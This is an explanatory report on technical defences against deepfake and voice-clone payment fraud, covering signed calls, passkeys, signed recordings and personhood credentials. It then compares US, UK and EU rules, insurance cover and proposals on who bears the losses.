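Even a valid signature does not identify the speaker. As *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out, the system authenticates the phone company, and the recipient has to rely on that company's claim about the number. A criminal who buys a number has the right to use it and can get an A. A criminal who has taken over someone else's number with a SIM swap can also get one. According to a figure the FCC quotes, the ten providers that generated the most robocalls gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they originated.

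STIR/SHAKEN makes it harder for an impostor to display the chief executive's number. It would not have helped at Fideuram, where the first message came through WhatsApp from a number the chairman didn't know.

### Authenticated calls

*AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017) identified both parties to a phone call by having their phones exchange proofs of identity over a data connection while the call was being set up. The recipient could see before answering whether the caller had proved the right to use the number. The exchange added at most 1.4 seconds to the call setup. The phones also exchanged short summaries of the sound during the call, which exposed 99% of tampered audio.

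The system needs a central server that both parties trust, and both need a data connection. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by hiding the proof in the speech itself. The program makes tiny changes to the sound, each lasting 40 milliseconds and carrying one bit. This gives 25 bits a second, so a 160-character text message would take about 45 seconds. The two phones use this slow channel to exchange a challenge and a response.

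CallShield's full check takes 63 seconds on average. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on clean audio and more than 95% of the time with common kinds of distortion. In the tests, it never accepted a caller who lacked the key. But CallShield uses a single secret key stored on both phones, instead of a private and public key pair. The two people have to exchange the key beforehand, so CallShield can't identify a stranger, and a thief can steal the key from either phone.

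Both systems remain research prototypes. Reaves and colleagues mention coordination between power companies as a use for theirs. A delay of 1.4 seconds would be acceptable in a control room, but a minute could be too long during an emergency.

### Safety numbers and key transparency

Signal and WhatsApp already give every user a key pair. The app's server passes on the public keys, so anyone who runs or hacks the server could substitute their own key and read the messages. Users can detect this by comparing safety numbers. Signal's is a 60-digit number that both phones calculate from the two users' public keys. If the numbers match when the users meet or scan each other's screens, nobody has substituted a key.

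Few people are likely to do this for every contact, but key transparency automates much of the checking. The provider keeps a public record of everyone's keys, and phones check that it shows the same key to everyone. The provider combines short fingerprints of the keys in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left. A phone can confirm one entry among two billion with about 31 fingerprints, because 2³¹ is slightly more than two billion. WhatsApp introduced such a record in 2023, and Apple added a similar check to iMessage later that year.

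These checks would have caught only some of the account thefts in the Signal campaign of 2026. When an attacker registers a victim's account on a new phone, the key normally changes and the victim's contacts see a notice. The same notice appears when someone buys a new phone, so it is easy to ignore. If the attacker instead adds a device to the victim's account, the safety number stays the same, because all devices linked to an account share one identity key.

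The checks also don't show whether an account belongs to the person whose name and photograph it displays. The impostor who wrote to Fideuram's chairman as Carlo Messina would have had a valid key for his own WhatsApp account.

### Passkeys for logins and approvals

A passkey is a key pair that a device creates for one website or app. The owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device includes the website's address in what it signs, so a fake login page at a different address can't obtain a signature that works on the real site. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same job.

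FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that five billion passkeys are in use. The alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, also commissioned a survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. It found that 68% of the organisations had introduced passkeys for staff or were testing or rolling them out, but passkeys were the main login method at only 30%. At 57%, employees still mostly used passwords, alone or with a code or app prompt that an impostor can trick them into sharing or approving.

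Most of these passkeys protect logins, and a login is different from consent to a payment. White (2026), in *Authentication does not equal authorization*, makes the point that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. Xavier proposes requiring the same kind of proof for an unusual payment request as for a login. For that to work well, the phone should display the payment and sign its details along with the challenge:

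signature = Sign(secret key, challenge + payee + account number + amount)

If anyone changes a digit of the account number after a payment is signed, the signature no longer matches. An executive who taps "approve" without seeing the payment details might think she is logging in when she is releasing €2 million.

### Signed recordings

Signatures can also show where a recording came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it together with a record of how the file was made. If anyone later alters the picture or sound, the file no longer matches the signed fingerprint. Leica began selling a camera with this feature in 2023, and Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

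A valid signature shows who or what signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The scene may still be fake, because a camera can sign a genuine recording of a screen that is playing a deepfake. A missing signature is weak evidence that a recording is fake, since most honest recordings have none and many websites remove signatures from uploaded files. It wouldn't have alerted the Arup employee, because ordinary video meetings aren't signed. The standard is more useful for published statements, such as a video in which a company announces new bank details.

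### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) examines credentials that let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person once and gives them at most one credential. The person then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the website that they hold a valid credential without revealing anything else.

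Such credentials could make automated fraud more expensive, because someone who wanted 5,000 false recruiters on a jobs site would need credentials from 5,000 people. But people may rent theirs out. Porcelli (2026) reports in *Clear Human Web* that this happened with Idena, an earlier system that tried to verify humans. Porcelli's own design openly allows people to let a program act for them, but limits how many visitors each person can appear as.

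Before making a large payment, a treasurer needs to know which person is calling. The credential shows only that the caller is human, which the false lawyer at Fideuram may well have been.

In November 2026 Porcelli described personhood credentials as a concept and a framework that nobody had deployed. His proposal would build on the digital identity wallets that every EU country must offer its residents for free. The largest working system with a similar aim is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and says it has verified about 18 million people.

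### A badge in the meeting

World ID for Zoom became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026. A participant first visits an Orb, which takes a picture and signs it, and the participant's phone stores the signed picture. At the meeting, the system compares that picture with a new selfie and with the face in the Zoom video (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video.

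A live face swap should fail this comparison, because the false face in the video won't match the operator's selfie. But the badge doesn't certify a name, so a look-alike who joined under someone else's name with his own World ID could in principle pass the check and get one. The company still has to make sure that the Zoom account belongs to the right employee.

After one check, the badge stays on the account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. During that time, someone who takes over the account might get the badge too. The host can reduce this risk by requesting a new check during the call, a feature that Zoom (2026) announced in April. According to SecurityBrief US, the system analyses only the video, so it doesn't test the voice.

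Few companies were known to use it by late 2026. World named five initial partners, including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, but did not name any bank as a customer. Torpey notes that Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera Capital, another of the partners, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. The Next Web (2026) reported that World had only about 1,500 Orbs operating in April.

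### One transfer, followed through

Suppose a treasurer receives a video call in which the chief executive seems to ask for €2 million for a law firm handling an acquisition. He can prepare the payment, but the bank will release it only when the executive has signed the payee, account number and amount with a key on her phone. When he enters the details, the real executive sees a request to pay a firm she has never heard of and rejects it. The treasurer doesn't have to judge the caller's face or ask an awkward question, and the executive finds out at once that someone is impersonating her.

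The caller may say that she has lost her phone. Real executives lose phones too, so the company should have registered a second key in advance, such as a hardware token kept in the office safe. If both keys are lost, someone should check her identity in person before registering a new one, and the company could wait a day before letting the new key approve payments. Signatures are pointless if the help desk registers a new key for anyone who phones with a convincing story. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 40% of organisations that were confident about recovery relied partly on a manager or colleague to vouch for the employee. Vouching is safe if the two meet in person, but over the phone the colleague may be hearing a cloned voice.

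If the impostors have also taken over the executive's email and messaging accounts, they can write to the treasurer from those accounts, but they still can't sign with the executive's key. The exception is a synced passkey, which the owner's cloud account copies between devices. Someone who takes over that cloud account may be able to copy the key too, so a key for large payments should stay on one device.

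Attackers can also try to add a key of their own. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes attackers who sent users false requests to set up a passkey and tricked them into registering a login method the attackers controlled. A payment system can block this by requiring an existing key to sign any request to add another. None of these measures helps if the attackers control the screen that displays the payments or, as at Binance, can give commands to the service that signs them.

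A supposed lawyer then phones the treasurer. The company has never dealt with this lawyer, so it has no public key on file. A signed phone number could show that the caller is allowed to use that number, and a government identity wallet might one day confirm the caller's legal name. Neither would show that the executive had hired the lawyer or that the account belonged to the law firm. The treasurer can look up the firm independently and call its switchboard. Even if he doesn't, the money won't be sent unless the executive signs.

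That protection fails if the lawyer has deceived her too. At Fideuram the chairman believed the acquisition was real, so he would presumably have signed all eleven transfers with his own key. The fraudsters gave the order in Messina's name, but they could not have obtained a signature from him. The company therefore has to require a signature from the person who supposedly made the decision, even when a trusted superior passes on the order.

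Finally, the caller gets angry and demands an exception. Suppose that an impostor has a 1% chance of tricking the executive into signing, a 2% chance of getting a new key through the recovery process and a 5% chance of talking the treasurer into an exception. If the impostor can try all three and the chances are independent, the chance of success is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95) = 7.8%

Without exceptions, it falls to 3.0%. The chance of forging the signature is too small to affect either figure. These percentages are invented, but they show why a longer key would not help while an override button remains. The bank should refuse an unsigned payment whatever the treasurer says. For real emergencies, the company can let a second director approve payments with her own key.

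### Cost, privacy and people without a key

Few people in a company approve payments, so giving each of them hardware tokens is cheap. If 20 approvers each need two €50 tokens, the total is €2,000. Connecting the tokens to old payment software may cost far more. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, organisations most often named compatibility with older systems (38%), budget (35%) and recovery (33%) as barriers to passkeys.

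The strongest criticism of keys concerns recovery, because a company must fall back on some other proof of identity whenever an employee loses a key. In the survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access, though only 38% were very confident. The survey did not measure how many impostors would get in through the same process.

The privacy objection applies much more to World, which asks people to have their irises scanned, than to passkeys. A passkey reveals little about its owner, and the fingerprint that unlocks it stays on the device. World's defenders point out that users keep their own images and that the software is open to inspection, but regulators have still objected to how it collects the data. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and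 excessive". While that order stands, staff in an office like Arup's in Hong Kong can't enrol locally. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data in 2025, and the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order the same year. Both found that offering people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent.

Keys can also exclude people. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 39% of organisations with technical concerns mentioned shared devices, such as those that shop or factory staff use. Websites that adopted Porcelli's design would admit only people with a European identity credential. An employer can give a hardware token to an approver who has no suitable phone, but someone without a European credential may have nobody to ask for one.

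## Legal duties to verify and who bears the loss

An accounts employee authorized to make large payments joins a video call with an AI impersonation of her chief executive and sends $5 million to a money mule's account. If nobody freezes the money in time, her employer will usually bear the loss, because the payment legally counts as the company's order.

The law mostly requires banks to carry out their customers' instructions, not to judge whether they are wise. In Philipp v Barclays (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's clear payment instruction, even if fraudsters deceived the customer into giving it. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to pay for callbacks and approval keys, and banks have a weaker one.

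### When an American bank has to refund

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with small variations, governs wire transfers by businesses. By default, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised order. Community Banking Connections, a Federal Reserve publication for small banks, explains when the bank can shift that loss to its customer. The two must have agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure for checking orders, and the bank must have followed it in good faith, along with any written limits the customer set. The order is then "effective", and the customer has to pay even if a thief sent it.

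The bank owes a refund only if the order was neither authorised nor effective. Materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law (2025) cite a 2024 federal decision in New York for this rule. The deceived employee's company cannot show that the order was unauthorised. Under the statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, an order is authorised if the sender approved it or is bound by it "under the law of agency", the rules on when an employee's acts bind the employer. The company gave the employee the power to pay, so her order binds it, and a court need not consider whether the bank's procedure was adequate. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), a legal blog, describes a court dismissing a claim for this reason after a hacker induced a bank's customer to order wire transfers.

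The result can change if the impostor deceives the bank instead. Suppose he clones the finance director's voice, phones the bank and orders the same $5 million transfer himself. Nobody at the company authorised it, so the bank has to refund the money unless it followed a commercially reasonable procedure.

Courts judge whether a bank's procedures are reasonable by considering the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do, according to JD Supra. In a 2012 case, thieves used malware to steal a small construction company's login details and answers to its security questions, then took more than $345,000 over seven days. The appeals court found the bank's procedures unreasonable and held that the bank could be liable, according to the law firm Vorys.

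Two years later another court sided with the bank over a fraudulent $440,000 transfer from an escrow company's account to Cyprus. The court rejected the company's argument that the bank should have compared each order with the company's normal payments, according to LexBlog (2014). The Arizona Banker (2014) adds that the court did not require the best procedure available and gave the bank credit for offering dual approval, which the company had declined. A bank can thus protect itself by offering a good control, even if the customer never uses it.

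New York's wording in force since June 2026, as reproduced by CounselStack, treats a weaker security procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed on record to be bound by payment orders made under it. A company that refuses dual approval because it slows payments may be accepting the risk of theft by outsiders as well as by impostors who deceive its staff.

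A 2022 revision of the model law, which states adopt separately, lists sounds, biometrics and callbacks as things a security procedure may use. A bank could argue that a voice check qualifies as one, but it would still have to persuade a court that the check was commercially reasonable now that free software can clone a voice.

### The bank that receives the money

The company could also sue the bank that held the mule's account. Studco, an American building supplier, tried this after an email impersonating one of its suppliers led it to send more than $550,000 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account.

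Studco won at first, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in March 2025. The court held that the credit union was liable only if it had "actual knowledge" of the mismatch (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025), not if it merely should have known (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the case that October (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025).

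The credit union's software had produced warnings about mismatched names, but staff did not routinely read them. Under this rule, a bank that reads such warnings risks liability it would avoid by ignoring them. The rule has a practical purpose, because banks process huge numbers of payments by account number and many names differ for innocent reasons. But it gives the receiving bank little reason to look for mules to protect people who aren't its customers.

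### Britain's refunds and their limits

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. The scheme covers individuals, microenterprises and eligible charities, according to Frontier Economics. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees and a small turnover, so an employer with a treasury department will rarely qualify.

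Refunds are also capped at £85,000 per claim, a limit that FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement* says covers over 99% of claims. A microenterprise that lost $5 million would get back roughly 2%. The scheme covers only payments within the United Kingdom, so a transfer sent directly to Hong Kong would not be refunded.

The scheme seems to work for those it protects. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics, in its independent review, estimated that the policy had reduced losses by £73 million a year. The firms that previously had the most fraud improved most, which the Payment Systems Regulator takes as a sign that the incentive works. But across all claims, including those outside the scheme, the reimbursement rate was only 65%. The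 regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

### The European name check and the new payment rules

Banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before every euro transfer since October 2025. In Portugal, the central bank's service checked 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). A bank that skips the check may have to refund the payment. The company bears the loss if the bank does the check and the names match, or if the bank warns the company's employee and she pays anyway. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments in one file.

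A proposed Payment Services Regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, including those in dollars, though it can't oblige a bank in Hong Kong to take part. The proposal's best-known provision would refund victims of bank impersonation, but the April text published by the Council of the EU (2026) limits the refund to consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. A company deceived by someone posing as its chief executive would meet neither condition.

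Two less prominent provisions could help it more. If the paying bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. If it doesn't suspend the payment, the payer bears none of the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The receiving bank must return the money when its reasons for suspicion are "clear and incontrovertible", and if the bank doesn't, the payer is again protected. In both cases the bank has to prove that it met its duty. Neither provision is on the regulation's list of rights that a business can sign away in its contract with the bank.

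The protection is still narrow. An unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion, so the company couldn't rely only on never having sent $5 million to this payee. A warning from the receiving bank, like the one Banco BPI sent to Fideuram, would be much stronger evidence against a paying bank that let later transfers go ahead.

The regulation would also let customers set spending limits. If someone raised a limit remotely, the increase would take effect after four hours by default, giving the employee time to make a callback. Customers could switch the delay off, but that change would also take effect only after the existing delay.

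None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and the rules on name checks after 27 months (Clifford Chance, *Impact of PSD3*, 2026). If the regulation enters into force in early 2027, those dates would fall in late 2028 and the spring of 2029.

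For a large company that sent $5 million on a false chief executive's orders, the results compare as follows:

| Rules | What the banks owe the company | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | The receiving bank actually knew that the name didn't match |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Little, since the company is too large for the scheme |
| EU, late 2026 | Nothing | A bank failed to carry out a required name check |
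| EU, proposed rules | Nothing | A bank had good reason to suspect fraud and let the payment through |

### What the insurer pays

The company may have crime insurance, but the loss may not fit any of the types of cover in its policy. Cover for funds transfer fraud typically applies when a thief gives the bank an order without the company's knowledge. Cover for computer fraud was written mainly for hacking. Many insurers therefore sell separate cover for social engineering, often with a much lower limit.

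American courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers losses of this kind. In 2014 an employee of Medidata, a New York software company, received emails, apparently from its president, about a confidential acquisition. Someone claiming to be a lawyer then phoned her, and the company sent almost $4.8 million. The insurer refused to pay, but in 2018 an appeals court ruled that Medidata's computer fraud insurance covered the loss, because the thieves had manipulated how their messages appeared in the company's email system. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, which alters nothing in the company's computers.

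Mississippi Silicon, a metal producer, lost just over $1 million after false emails gave it new bank details for a supplier. Its insurance policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering, and in 2021 an appeals court held that only the smaller limit applied.

If the company in the $5 million example had a social engineering limit of $250,000, it would bear at least $4.75 million, or 95% of the loss. Some policies also require a callback before a large payment or a change of bank details, and the insurer might pay nothing if an employee skipped it. Such a condition gives the insurer more power over a company's procedures than its bank has. An insurer may also cover the whole loss, as Euler Hermes did for the British energy firm in 2019.

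### Rules against the impersonation itself

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. The law applies mainly to calls to mobile phones and homes, and lets recipients sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling may help against mass calling, but a $1,500 penalty will hardly deter someone from stealing $5 million, which is already a serious crime. The ruling also carries less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts hearing such lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the law.

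The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, fits the example better. It prohibits posing as a government agency, a business, or an officer of either, whether or not the impostor uses AI. The commission can seek civil penalties and money for victims in federal court, if it can find the impostors and their assets. In February 2024 it also proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of private individuals and to make companies liable for supplying tools they know, or have reason to know, others will use for illegal impersonation. That extension does not appear to have become a final rule.

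Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the penalties. House members Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would increase the maximum punishment for fraud committed with AI and make impersonating federal officials with AI a specific crime, following fake messages sent in the names of Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio. A Senate bill from Shelley Moore Capito and Amy Klobuchar would prohibit using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026. Both would overlap with existing law, which already prohibits wire fraud and posing as a federal official to obtain money or documents, with or without AI.

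A package of bills on payments fraud has made more progress. The House Financial Services Committee advanced it on 30 June 2026, after a dispute over whether federal standards should replace state ones, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). The package aims to give banks more freedom to act against fraud. That might help a company with $5 million in transit more than a longer prison sentence for a thief abroad would.

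In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, alerted banks to criminals' use of deepfakes, especially false identity documents, to open accounts. The alert listed warning signs, such as a customer using third-party webcam software during a live identity check, and asked banks to include a special code in their suspicious activity reports when they suspect a deepfake. It gave victims no right to a refund, but it could make it harder to open the accounts that receive stolen money. The code could also produce better figures on AI fraud than victims' complaints do, because banks can examine the documents and video themselves.

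### Who should pay

The case for making banks pay for these losses is that they can spot signs of fraud that their customers can't see. A bank can see that a new account has received several large transfers from strangers and sent the money abroad within the hour. It has less reason to build a system that acts on such signs if other people bear the loss.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $5 million. Expected losses total $5 million a year. A monitoring system that costs the bank $1 million a year would halve those losses, saving $2.5 million. If the companies bear every loss, the bank saves nothing by buying the system. If the bank has to refund half of each loss, it saves $1.25 million, which is more than the system costs, so it has a reason to buy it.

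The same example can illustrate the opposing argument, that refunds make companies less careful. Suppose callbacks cost each company $2,200 a year and prevent 80% of the losses. A company that bears the whole loss saves $4,000 and makes the calls. If the bank refunds half, the company saves at most $2,000 and stops. Callbacks alone would have cost $3.2 million a year in total, with $2.2 million for the calls and $1 million in remaining losses. With the bank's system and no callbacks, the total is $3.5 million, so the refund rule raises the total cost slightly. If callbacks cost $3,000 per company instead, the rule would lower it.

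These numbers are invented, but there is some real evidence from Britain. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator has seen no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, and that the review found no significant moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays. That weakens the objection for consumers. It is weaker evidence about companies, which might choose not to pay for a second approver if a bank guaranteed their losses. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, also notes that payment firms serving businesses often pass reimbursement costs on to their customers, which removes the incentive the refund was meant to create.

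Making the refund depend on the company's own precautions would answer much of this objection. The bank could owe half the loss only if the company had called a number on file to confirm the payment and had two people approve it. Companies would then have more reason to make these calls, and banks would still have a reason to watch for money mules. Banks and companies would probably argue about whether a particular call was good enough, as companies and insurers already do.

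The Paypers reports that British banks want technology and telephone companies to share the cost of fraud, since many frauds begin on those companies' services. The proposed EU regulation would require telecoms providers to take measures against impersonation, including false caller numbers, but that provision would not make them refund victims. Phone companies could reasonably be asked to pay when they ignore a known fraudulent caller or hand a customer's number to a thief, but they have little control over WhatsApp messages like the one that began the Fideuram fraud.

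AI providers are harder still to hold liable. A company that sells voice clones could require proof that the speaker agreed, and a court could reasonably ask why it didn't. But the victim would first have to show which program made the voice, and in most known cases nobody has established that. A broad liability rule would also burden people who use cloned voices for dubbing, audiobooks or speech after an illness, while a thief could switch to a free program. The FTC's proposed test would hold a supplier liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the illegal use, which would spare most honest providers. Under that test, the company in the example wouldn't get its money back unless it could identify the tool and prove that the tool's supplier knew or had reason to know.
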